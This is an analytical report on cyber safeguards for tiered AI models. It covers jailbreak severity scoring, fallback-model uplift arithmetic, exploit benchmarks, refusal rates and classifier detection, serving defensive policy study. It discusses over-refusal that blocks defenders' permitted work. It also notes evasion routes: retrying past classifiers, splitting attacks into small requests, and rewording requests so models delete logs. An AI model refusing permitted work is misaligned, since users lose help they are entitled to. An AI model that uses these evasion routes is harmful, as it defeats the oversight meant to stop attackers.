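When Fable 5 came out, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". If everyone could use it on their own code, he said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), defenders could work as fast as attackers. Project Glasswing, which most companies were not part of, gives an idea of what defenders can gain from access. Its partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, Help Net Security reported.

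Blocks can affect much more than offensive work. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee, head of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, found in early testing that Fable 5 switched routine incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that cyber requests are unusually hard to classify. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the fields where it has the fewest false positives. Those fields are biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, and do not include cyber.

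These drawbacks complicate the fourth step of the argument. A more capable model is more useful to both defenders and attackers, so blocking requests to it prevents more harm but also withholds more help. If one in every 1,000 requests for a task comes from an attacker, blocking the task is worthwhile only when stopping that attacker prevents more harm than the block causes the other 999 users. Stronger models need stricter rules only if harm grows faster with capability than benefit does.

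Linder and colleagues point out that defensive benefits accumulate across many users, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. A modest improvement in a model could therefore do great harm if it makes one of those attacks possible.

Writing exploits fits this pattern better than finding vulnerabilities, because defenders can repair flaws they learn about. Anthropic cites a long-standing view in the security community that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly. Developers therefore have to weigh harm against benefit separately for each task. Anthropic did this for Opus 5, allowing users to search source code for vulnerabilities but not to generate exploits.

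### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic has proposed a way to score uplift, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale grades jailbreaks rather than models. But a jailbreak gives an attacker the abilities that the safeguards were blocking, so an assessor has to estimate the model's uplift to grade the jailbreak.

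The scale has four axes. This table combines Anthropic's draft with the summary by Resilient Cyber.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
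| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a technique known only to a trusted researcher | Already public |

Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total to a level from 0 to 4. Level 0 is "None" or "Informational", and the others are Low, Medium, High and Critical. Each level is several times more serious than the one below it. If each were four times as serious, for example, a level 4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak. Assessors can raise the result but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the scores seem to underestimate the danger, for instance because the developer will need a long time to fix the problem.

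A jailbreak with zero capability gain stays at level 0 on the initial scoring, however broad, easy or well known it is. A technique that removed every cyber safeguard from a very weak model could therefore score 0. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell good results from bad ones.

None of the axes includes the model's price or rank, though cost could count indirectly. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a technique can be severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires.

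### A moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that many Java programs use. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and getting it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool could do at the time. The capability gain and the severity would both be high. If the same thing happened today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

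By the same reasoning, a developer can sometimes loosen a model's safeguards even though the model hasn't changed. As other tools catch up, the model adds less to what attackers can already do, and a block that once prevented harm now mainly inconveniences defenders.

A sensible baseline for measuring a model's uplift includes only the help that attackers can actually get while other models' safeguards are on. Opus 5 was already on general sale when Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, but its classifiers blocked exploit writing for ordinary users. If the baseline had included everything Opus 5 could do, Sonnet 5.5 would have offered almost no uplift, and Anthropic could have released it without safeguards.

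Competition between developers creates another difficulty. If two companies each release a model with the same new skill and weak safeguards, each can cite the other's model as evidence that the skill is widely available. Their own releases would have raised the baseline against which they judge their safeguards.

Resilient Cyber compares the draft jailbreak scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. That system's basic scores leave out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how important the affected computer is. The jailbreak scale similarly leaves out what the model can access, which partly determines the danger. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is a smaller problem than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers.

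Resilient Cyber also warns that the scale will lack credibility if its owners and maintainers are the companies whose models it grades. It suggests that an industry body, such as the security organisation OWASP, take on that role instead. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government set up its own process for assessing the severity of jailbreaks and adjusting its response.

### How the fallback model sets a floor

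The idea of uplift also helps to show how much a fallback can achieve. Let u(m) be the uplift from the main model and u(f) the uplift from the fallback model. Let p be the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier fails to flag. The expected uplift per harmful request is then

p·u(m) + (1 − p)·u(f)

With illustrative values of u(m) = 10, u(f) = 2 and p = 5%, missed requests contribute 0.5 and flagged requests 1.9, for a total of 2.4. Cutting the miss rate to 1% would lower the total to 2.08. Even a perfect classifier could not bring it below 2, because every harmful request would still get the fallback model's help.

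Dianne Penn of Anthropic gave an example in Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* in which a college student's request for help finding vulnerabilities goes from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. If the student means harm, any uplift comes from Opus 4.8.

A weaker fallback model lowers the minimum expected uplift. With u(f) = 1 and a miss rate of 5%, the expected uplift is 1.45, which is lower than even a perfect classifier could achieve with the original fallback model. This favours using the weaker fallback model on Sonnet 5.5, although defenders whom the classifier flags by mistake would also get the weaker model.

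The fallback model's own checks can lower the total further. If those checks block a share b of the harmful requests that reach the fallback model, the formula becomes

p·u(m) + (1 − p)·(1 − b)·u(f)

| Share blocked by the fallback model's checks (b) | Expected uplift at p = 5% | Expected uplift at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

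Improving the main classifier reduces expected uplift much more when the fallback model also has strong checks. Cutting the main classifier's miss rate from 5% to 1% reduces expected uplift by 80% if the fallback model blocks everything, but by only 13% if it blocks nothing. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both have cyber safeguards, so the floor on expected uplift from clearly harmful requests is probably lower than the simple formula suggests.

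Blocking flagged requests outright would not remove the floor as long as anyone can choose the fallback model directly.

The formula also treats each request as a single attempt. With a 5% miss rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. With the original numbers, the expected uplift from the best of the ten answers is about 5.2. Attackers can also split an attack into small requests that each offer little uplift. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging requests one at a time can miss this, and recommend additional controls that examine multiple requests together.

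### The same safeguards on every model

A developer could avoid these estimates by giving all its models the same safeguards. A request for ransomware is malicious whichever model receives it. Users would have one set of rules to learn, attackers would have no less guarded model to switch to, and a testing error would never leave a strong model unprotected.

Linder and colleagues offer a possible basis for such a policy. They classify requests by technical content and define complexity without reference to what current models can do. A developer could use their framework to decide in advance how to treat requests that no model can yet carry out.

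Uniform safeguards would have to be strict enough for the strongest model, so on weaker models they would obstruct defenders while preventing little harm. Help Net Security reported that in a test of multi-stage cyber operations without safeguards, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Giving Haiku the wide safety margin of Opus 5.5 would block a good deal of harmless work to stop attacks that would mostly fail.

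The case for uniform rules is stronger for requests with almost no legitimate use. Blocking ransomware development hardly hinders defenders on any model, and Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all block it.

A developer can also classify requests in the same way on every model and vary only how much it blocks. Linder and colleagues allow for this, giving examples of stricter and more permissive policies and letting each organisation choose based on its tolerance for risk. Anthropic did much the same when it widened the safety margin on Opus 5.5.

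### Restriction by verified identity

Another approach is to restrict users instead of requests, since a user's stated purpose proves little. Linder and colleagues found that three frontier models refused a request to copy credentials and delete logs but complied when the same request had a different introduction. A developer could vet its users once, relying on evidence instead of their claims, and then let them work without interruption.

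Anthropic's test shows how much difference this can make. The company ran Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage cyber challenges, five times each, under the safeguards for different access levels. The results are from Help Net Security's report on the Cyber Verification Program.

| Access | Runs with a block | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
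| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Every run used the same model, so the differences come from the safeguards. An approved red team can do work with Opus 5.5 that the general public cannot.

Verification is harder to apply to everyone. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project or a developer with one urgent security problem may not apply, or may not be able to wait for a decision. Identity can also be hard to check at scale. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide when the export controls took effect because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

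The developer would still have to decide what unverified people may do. Verification protects nothing if they may use every model freely, but if they may use none, most defenders lose access even to models too weak to be dangerous. It is reasonable to set these limits by each model's capability and use verification for the exceptions. Linder and colleagues likewise propose separate request policies for different levels of verification.

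### Lighter safeguards on cheap models

Some cheap models may not need strict safeguards because attackers have alternatives. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. If such a model can do everything a cheap commercial model can, blocking requests on the commercial model does not stop attackers and only makes the product worse for defenders. Cheaper models are usually less capable, so free equivalents are likely to appear sooner. Log4Shell seems to support this view, since the uplift disappeared once other tools could find the flaw.

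The reasoning is sound where a real equivalent exists, and an argument based on uplift leads to the same conclusion. But a low price does not show that an equivalent exists. Sonnet 5.5 has roughly the cyber skill of Opus 5, so the question is whether attackers can get that level of skill elsewhere without safeguards. That depends on how far open-weight models trail, and can vary by task. Some attackers may also lack the hardware and technical knowledge to use an open-weight model.

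Anthropic does not set safeguards by price, since Haiku 5.5 is far cheaper than Haiku 4.5 but has stricter ones.

### Leaving out cyber training

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring dangerous skills by withholding cyber training. If the model cannot write exploits, no jailbreak can make it do so, and the developer does not need a classifier that interrupts harmless work.

Anthropic tried this with Opus 5 and was able to give it cyber classifiers that Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* describes as "proportionally less restrictive" than those on Fable 5. Mowshowitz doubts that the method will work for long but accepts that it can gain time and give defenders better access to a strong tool.

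However, cyber skill also grows with general ability, as it did in both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so a developer still has to test the finished model.

Withholding training also disadvantages defenders. Anthropic said it trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch vulnerabilities because it did not want to rely on general progress alone to equip defenders. It made the opposite choice with Opus 5. Training a model to repair flaws but not to write exploits would only partly separate the two skills, because the tasks share many steps.

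### When tests understate a model

Setting safeguards by capability works only if the developer knows what a model can do, and tests can miss abilities that a skilled user would bring out. Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker than Fable 5 in biology partly because Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. Mowshowitz replied that a competent user could correct both faults with better instructions, and that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit". An attacker could likewise use better instructions to get more out of a model in cyber work.

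The time limit on a test can also change the result. Mowshowitz notes that on two exploit-writing tests, Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit. A developer that ran only the shorter test would have underestimated Mythos 5.

Cheaper models pose an additional risk because a developer may test them less thoroughly. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess whether Haiku 5.5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It left out the tests with human experts and participants because the model was not at the frontier. This saves effort on a model that is probably weaker, but if a developer applied the same rule to cyber tests, a model's rank would determine how thoroughly it was tested for dangerous skills. An attacker can also divide work among several models, so a developer that assesses each one alone may underestimate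 the risk.

A developer can allow for these errors by testing the model without safeguards, with plenty of time and skilled prompting, and by making the safeguards somewhat stricter than the results require. Anthropic added this kind of margin for Sonnet 5, which received safeguards designed for more capable Opus models. However, a larger margin blocks more harmless work. If a developer makes the margin large enough to cover any possible error, every model gets the strictest safeguards, and the advantages of setting them by capability disappear.

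## Tests of what cheaper models can do in cyber operations

Anthropic does most of the testing of its own models' cyber skills. In the system card for Opus 5, it reports five cyber tests and says it switched off the safeguards for all of them. The scores therefore show what an attacker could do after getting past every safeguard, which is more than an ordinary customer can do. Four tests deal with individual flaws and the fifth with whole attacks.

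### Finding and exploiting individual flaws

By early 2026, a mid-tier model had almost caught up with the tier above on CyberGym, an older test. Each of its 1,507 tasks requires a model to reproduce a known vulnerability by writing an input that triggers it. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 out of 1, the more expensive Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, and Mythos Preview scored 0.83, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*. Anthropic left CyberGym out of the Opus 5 card because the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

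In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw without hints about where it might be. Anthropic built the test from a Google project of the same name, which feeds malformed inputs to widely used open-source programs to make them crash. The model gets a fully patched program and an entry point for its inputs. The version for Opus 5 had about 830 entry points from 228 projects. A crash caused by faulty memory handling earns 0.2 points, and the score rises as the model gains more control over the program's memory, up to 1.0 for controlling what the program does next.

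Opus 5 scored on 79.4% of targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8. However, Opus 5 earned the full 1.0 on only 4 targets, while Mythos 5 did so on 13. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 therefore differed mostly in what they achieved after finding a flaw.

ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, measures that later stage in more detail. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to write an exploit that works with V8's usual protections turned on. The test has 16 checkpoints. The early ones cover reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, or running any code the attacker chooses. Software checks each result under several memory layouts, so a model cannot pass by copying an address it saw.

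Anthropic gave each model five attempts per vulnerability without interruption, then five more in which the software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early, for a total of 410 runs per model. The checkpoint averages below come from the second set of runs, and the complete exploits come from both sets.

| Model | Average checkpoints reached, of 16 | Complete exploits, of 410 runs |
|---|---|---|
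| Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

Opus 5 reached about twice as many checkpoints as Opus 4.8 but wrote about 50 times as many complete exploits. An exploit works only when every stage works, so moderate progress on the stages can produce a sudden rise in complete exploits. Sonnet 5 wrote none, but that result is little help in predicting how soon a later Sonnet might succeed.

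With its safeguards off, Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 5.5, achieved arbitrary code execution in 4 of 410 runs on known V8 flaws, Help Net Security reported. The article does not name the test, but the target and number of runs match ExploitBench. Four successes are too few to rank Haiku 5.5 above Sonnet 5 on this test. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, all four successes would come from Haiku by chance about 1 time in 16.

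Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, built a test from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in version 148. The test sorts the crashes into 50 categories and gives the model five attempts at each category to produce an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. The model must also work out which crashes are useful. It attacks only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally confines a compromised web page, so a full score does not amount to a working attack on a Firefox user.

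Anthropic reports that neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Sonnet 5 produced a working exploit in this test, although Sonnet 5 had slightly more partial successes. Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Partial and full successes together reached 87.2% for Opus 5 and 90.0% for Mythos 5, so again the two models differed mainly in how often they finished the exploit.

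ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. Researchers at UC Berkeley developed it with collaborators at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other institutions. Anthropic describes a version with 869 tasks, of which 502 involve ordinary applications, 181 V8, and 186 the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports 898 tasks, so scores from the two versions may not be directly comparable.

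For each task, the model receives the source code, an input that triggers the flaw and a running copy of the target. It must run unauthorised code on the target and read a secret generated for that attempt. A judge model then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw, because models sometimes break in through a different one. In Anthropic's tests, the model that wrote the exploit was also the judge, so misreading its own work would distort its score.

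Haiku 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym is better evidence of progress than the four V8 successes, because ExploitGym covers many more targets. Haiku 5.5 remained well below Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security.

### Planning and carrying out whole attacks

Besides writing an exploit, an intruder has to explore the network, choose a route, move between machines and recover from mistakes. The AI security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can do these things in the right order. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents and runs them on simulated networks with working services, defensive monitoring and simulated employees. It writes each scenario from scratch and keeps the set private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

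Anthropic used nine of the challenges and reported the average share of attempts that each model completed. The averages were 3.3% for Sonnet 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5.

In a later test of multi-stage operations without safeguards, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% of the challenges, compared with 3.3% for Haiku 5.5 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's description of the test fits CyScenarioBench, but the article does not name it.

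The next table collects the results for eight models. A dagger marks a score that Help Net Security reported without naming the test. Each of these scores is in the column it appears to match. A dash means the table's sources give no matching score.

| Model | V8 exploits, of 410 runs | Complete Firefox exploits | OSS-Fuzz targets with any success | OSS-Fuzz targets with full control | Multi-stage challenges completed |
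|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 4† | – | – | – | 3.3%† |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0.0% | – | – | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | – | – | 46.1%† |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 8.8% | 38.5% | 0 | 24.4% |
| Opus 5 | 99 | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 | 33.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | – | 67.6%† |
| Mythos 5 | 132 | 88.4% | 80% | 13 | 47.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 has few scores here because Anthropic tested it earlier in the year with a different set of tests. Those tests were Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition problems, and separate exercises in areas such as web security, cryptography and networks.

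Opus 5.5 also has few scores here, but it at least matched Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 did the same against Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 should therefore be at least about as strong as Mythos 5 on tests that all three models took.

If the multi-stage results come from the same test, the Sonnet tier's score rose from 3.3% to 46.1% in three months. Haiku 5.5 matched Sonnet 5 at a twentieth of its token price, or a quarter of its price for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Prompts in long attacks can easily exceed that length, because the model has to keep rereading its earlier work.

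### Is Sonnet 5.5 comparable to Opus 5?

On multi-stage attacks, Sonnet 5.5 appears to be stronger than Opus 5. Its completion rate was 46.1%, compared with 33.7% for Opus 5, and was within a percentage point of Mythos 5's. If so, Anthropic's word "comparable" understates what the cheaper model can do.

The lead is less certain than it looks because the test is small. With nine challenges, solving one more every time adds 11.1 points, so a single scenario that suited Sonnet 5.5 could account for most of the gap. Anthropic may also have changed the set, since it used ten multi-stage challenges when it tested Opus 5.5 under different levels of verified access. If it had added one challenge to the original nine and Sonnet 5.5 had solved the new one every time, Sonnet 5.5's score on the original nine would be 40.1%, still higher than Opus 5's. If Anthropic replaced several challenges, the two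 scores would not be comparable.

The evidence on exploit writing is weaker. Help Net Security reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored well above Haiku 5.5 on ExploitGym, but outscoring Haiku is little evidence that Sonnet matches Opus 5. Opus 5's own results also vary by test. It produced three-quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, about three-fifths as many on Firefox, and fewer than a third as many on OSS-Fuzz. A model could match Opus 5 at finding flaws and still be much worse at exploiting them. The claim that Sonnet 5.5 matches Opus 5 at writing exploits therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's own summary judgement.

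Sonnet 5.5 is clearly weaker than Opus 5.5 on the multi-stage test, where it trails by 21.5 points. This is despite Sonnet 5.5 beating Opus 5.5 on the coding test Terminal-Bench and scoring close to it on Anthropic's general capability index, where Anthropic reports 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Opus 5.5. An attacker who needs a model to complete an intrusion still gains a good deal from using Opus 5.5, the more expensive model, if its safeguards can be bypassed.

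### Cyber ranges run by the UK AI Security Institute

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Opus 5. Anthropic gave early versions of the model to the UK AI Security Institute, which tested them on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic reprinted the institute's findings in the Opus 5 card.

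The range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which the institute judged comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

"Doing Life" is similar but adds basic defences. Every machine has antivirus software, older and less secure network protocols are disabled, and computers sign their traffic so that an intruder cannot alter it in transit. No model has completed this range. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one step further than any other model, but on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models.

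The third range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 captured three of the five flags that mark progress. Mythos Preview is the only model to have completed the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute drew no strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack industrial systems. Failure on this range may be weak evidence about a model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because The Decoder reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck on the ordinary computer network that leads to the controls.

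The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. It rated Opus 5 about equal to Mythos 5 at this, whereas Anthropic's tests put Opus 5 well behind. The difference may come from the kind of work tested. The institute fills its ranges with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and an attacker can make a lot of progress using these without writing a difficult new exploit.

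These networks are also easier to attack than real ones. They are small, and although the software records signs of an intrusion, no one acts on them, so the model can make detectable mistakes and continue. The model also starts inside the network with a stated objective, so it does not have to choose a victim or find a way in. On the other hand, the institute expects that a larger token allowance would improve the results.

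Anthropic's Transparency Hub summary of Sonnet 5.5 mentions no outside cyber test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested that model before release, though not necessarily for cyber skill. If Sonnet 5.5 is comparable to Opus 5, it could probably also take over a small, weakly defended network. This inference combines the institute's results for Opus 5 with Anthropic's comparison of the two models, and a range test of Sonnet 5.5 would check it directly.

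Outside testers can try Sonnet 5.5 now that it is commercially available, but they can measure what the model itself can do only if Anthropic turns off the safeguards for them.

### Price and repeated attempts

A cheaper model can be the better choice for an attacker even if it fails more often. Suppose that a budget covers 20 attempts with a model that succeeds 5% of the time, or 10 attempts with a model that costs twice as much and succeeds 8% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

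1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. The cheaper model succeeds at least once 64% of the time and the more expensive one 57% of the time. To draw level, the expensive model would need a success rate of 9.75%.

Opus 5.5's tokens also cost twice as much as Sonnet 5.5's. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, an attacker can make two attempts with Sonnet 5.5 for the price of one with Opus 5.5. If the multi-stage scores are treated as success rates, the attacker would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts with Sonnet 5.5, compared with 68% in one attempt with Opus 5.5.

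That 71% is an upper limit, because a model's failures are rarely independent. Sonnet 5.5's average could combine challenges it nearly always solves with others it never solves, and retrying the others would achieve nothing. In the extreme case, a second attempt would leave the figure at 46%. The same applies to Haiku 5.5's four V8 exploits. If all four were for the same flaw, an attacker who needed an exploit for a different one could pay for hundreds of runs and get nothing.

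A model's low price helps an attacker more with preparing an attack than with carrying it out, because failures during preparation are less likely to be noticed. An attacker can write an exploit against a private copy of the software and fail a thousand times without anyone knowing. On a live network that defenders are watching, a few failures may be enough to alert them.

The token price also doesn't determine the cost of an attempt, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Pogorelec noted that Sonnet 5.5's cost advantage over Opus 5.5 largely disappears at higher effort settings. If an attempt cost the same with either model, the more capable one would be better value.

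Token prices can be a misleading guide to what a model costs to run, as a cyber ranking by the testing company Vals AI shows. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.42% at a cost of $4.01, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70.30% at $4.84, although Fable 5.1's tokens cost five times as much as Sonnet 5's. Fable's safeguards may have ended some runs early, which would lower both its score and its cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.63% at $0.40, slightly higher than Sonnet 5 for about a twelfth of the cost.

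Prices can fall without any change in the model. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, it halved the price of having Sonnet 5.5 reread text it has already processed. Help Net Security reports that this makes most agent tasks about 20% cheaper. A budget that paid for 20 attempts would now pay for 25, and in the example above the chance of at least one success would rise from 64% to 72%.

### How tests can misstate the risk

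A test that has become too easy makes models look more alike than they are. The research organisation Epoch AI found this when comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Scores on many early tests were close to the maximum, so they barely reflected Mythos Preview's much greater ability to develop exploits. Harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the gap clearly. A mid-tier model that matches a frontier model on an easy test may therefore still be less capable.

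Too small a budget can have the same effect. On "The Last Ones", the newest models pull ahead sharply only after the first million tokens, according to The Decoder, while older models such as GPT-4o level off early. Anthropic raised the time limit on ExploitBench from 5 hours to 12 so that models with longer thinking would not run out of time before using all their turns.

Telling Opus 5 to keep trying also increased its average on ExploitBench from 9.62 checkpoints to 10.14. Anthropic used the benchmark's standard software and built no special tools to improve the result. An experienced attacker might build such tools, so the published scores are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the models can do.

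The choice of targets also limits how far the results apply. ExploitBench covers only Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Firefox test covers only Firefox's. About a fifth of ExploitGym also involves Chrome's engine. Browsers are valuable targets, but skill at attacking them may not carry over to hospital software or office routers. Those systems may also be much easier to break into than a modern browser.

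Results for an unfinished model may not apply to the version customers receive. The institute tested early versions of Opus 5, and Haiku 5.5's multi-stage score comes from a pre-release version. According to Epoch AI, some people underestimated Mythos Preview because they were discussing an earlier version, and assessments changed once testers had the April version.

Cheaper models are more exposed to these errors when they receive less testing, as Haiku 5.5 did for chemical and biological risks. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it may skip its most demanding studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people, for models that "do not push the capability frontier", because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of catastrophic risk. That reasoning holds when a cheaper model is weaker than one Anthropic has already studied in the same field. Sonnet 5.5 is weaker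 than Opus 5.5, which clearly beat it on the multi-stage test. But Anthropic chose Sonnet 5.5's safeguards by comparing it with Opus 5, and the Opus 5.5 results cannot show whether Sonnet 5.5 writes exploits as well as Opus 5.

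## Tests of whether the safeguards block misuse

Anthropic switches the safeguards off to test what a model can do. To test the safeguards themselves, Anthropic and outside testers measure how often the model itself refuses harmful requests, how often the classifiers flag them, and how well the whole system holds up against people who keep trying to get past it. These results are easy to confuse, but a model that often fails to refuse can still be well protected by its classifiers. Classifiers that catch every harmful request in a prepared test can still fail against someone who adapts to them.

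### Refusal by the model alone

The best comparison across price tiers is a test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic gave each model 61 cyber-related requests that its usage policy prohibits, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive requests that the policy permits, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards that customers encounter.

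In another test, Anthropic gave the models control of a computer and asked them to do 112 harmful tasks. The tasks involved collecting people's data without permission, spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse, so the test covers much more than cyberattacks.

| Model | Prohibited coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
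| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

More expensive models did not always refuse more often. Mythos 5.1 refused most often, but Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than Opus 5.5 in both tests, even though its tokens cost as little as one-fortieth as much. The largest difference is between the two generations of Haiku. The newer Haiku also helped with 98.9% of the permitted security requests, up from 88.7%, so it got better at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones rather than simply refusing more.

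The differences among the four newer models are small for a test of this size. Sonnet 5.5 refused about 26 more of the 610 prohibited runs than Opus 5.5. Three requests that Sonnet always refused and Opus always accepted would produce a larger gap, of 30 runs. If each model treated a request the same way all ten times, the test would effectively have only 61 data points, and each score would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

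The more expensive models also did no better on a broader test of harmful requests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages and was again run without the production safeguards. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 gave harmless answers to 96.67% of the requests, Opus 5 to 96.34% and Fable 5.1 to 94.67%. The more expensive models did better on acceptable requests about sensitive subjects. Sonnet 5 needlessly refused 0.59% of these, Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Fable 5.1 refused none. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more permitted ones, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5.

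Whether a model refuses can also depend on what the user claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which is a serious weakness in cyber work.

A developer therefore can't infer a model's refusal rate from its tier and has to measure it for each model. The rates measured so far are too low to rely on refusal alone. Sonnet 5.5 failed to refuse 14.8% of the prohibited runs. It could be accepting the same nine requests every time, or accepting any request about one time in seven. An attacker could exploit the first pattern by finding those requests and the second by trying again.

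A failure to refuse also matters more when the model is skilled. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 accepted prohibited requests at similar rates, but Opus 5.5 is far better at carrying out multi-stage attacks. Refusal training therefore leaves much more risk with Opus 5.5, and the classifiers have to reduce that risk.

### How much the classifiers catch

Anthropic ran ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, on Fable 5 with its safeguards on. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%). The other three runs did not necessarily produce a working exploit.

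The classifiers flagged the runs after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. A turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. The classifiers therefore usually stopped the work early, but not immediately. Anthropic found that they also fired consistently on its other cyber capability tests.

Opus 5.5 did at least as well in the test of access levels described earlier, where the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. But both results come from capability challenges, which aren't designed to evade a classifier, so they show how the safeguards handle an openly offensive task.

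For Fable 5.1, Anthropic assembled harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk dual-use categories and measured the share that the classifiers flagged (the detection rate). It says that the classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning that they reached the top of its scale, so the test cannot measure any further improvement. It also cannot show how the classifiers would respond to wording they have never encountered.

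Another test in the same system card directly examined a mid-tier model, Sonnet 5. Anthropic sampled customers' requests to find vulnerabilities and had a language model grade them. Anthropic then separated searches of compiled programs, which the classifiers on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 should block, from searches of source code, which they should allow. Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the harmful searches of compiled programs.

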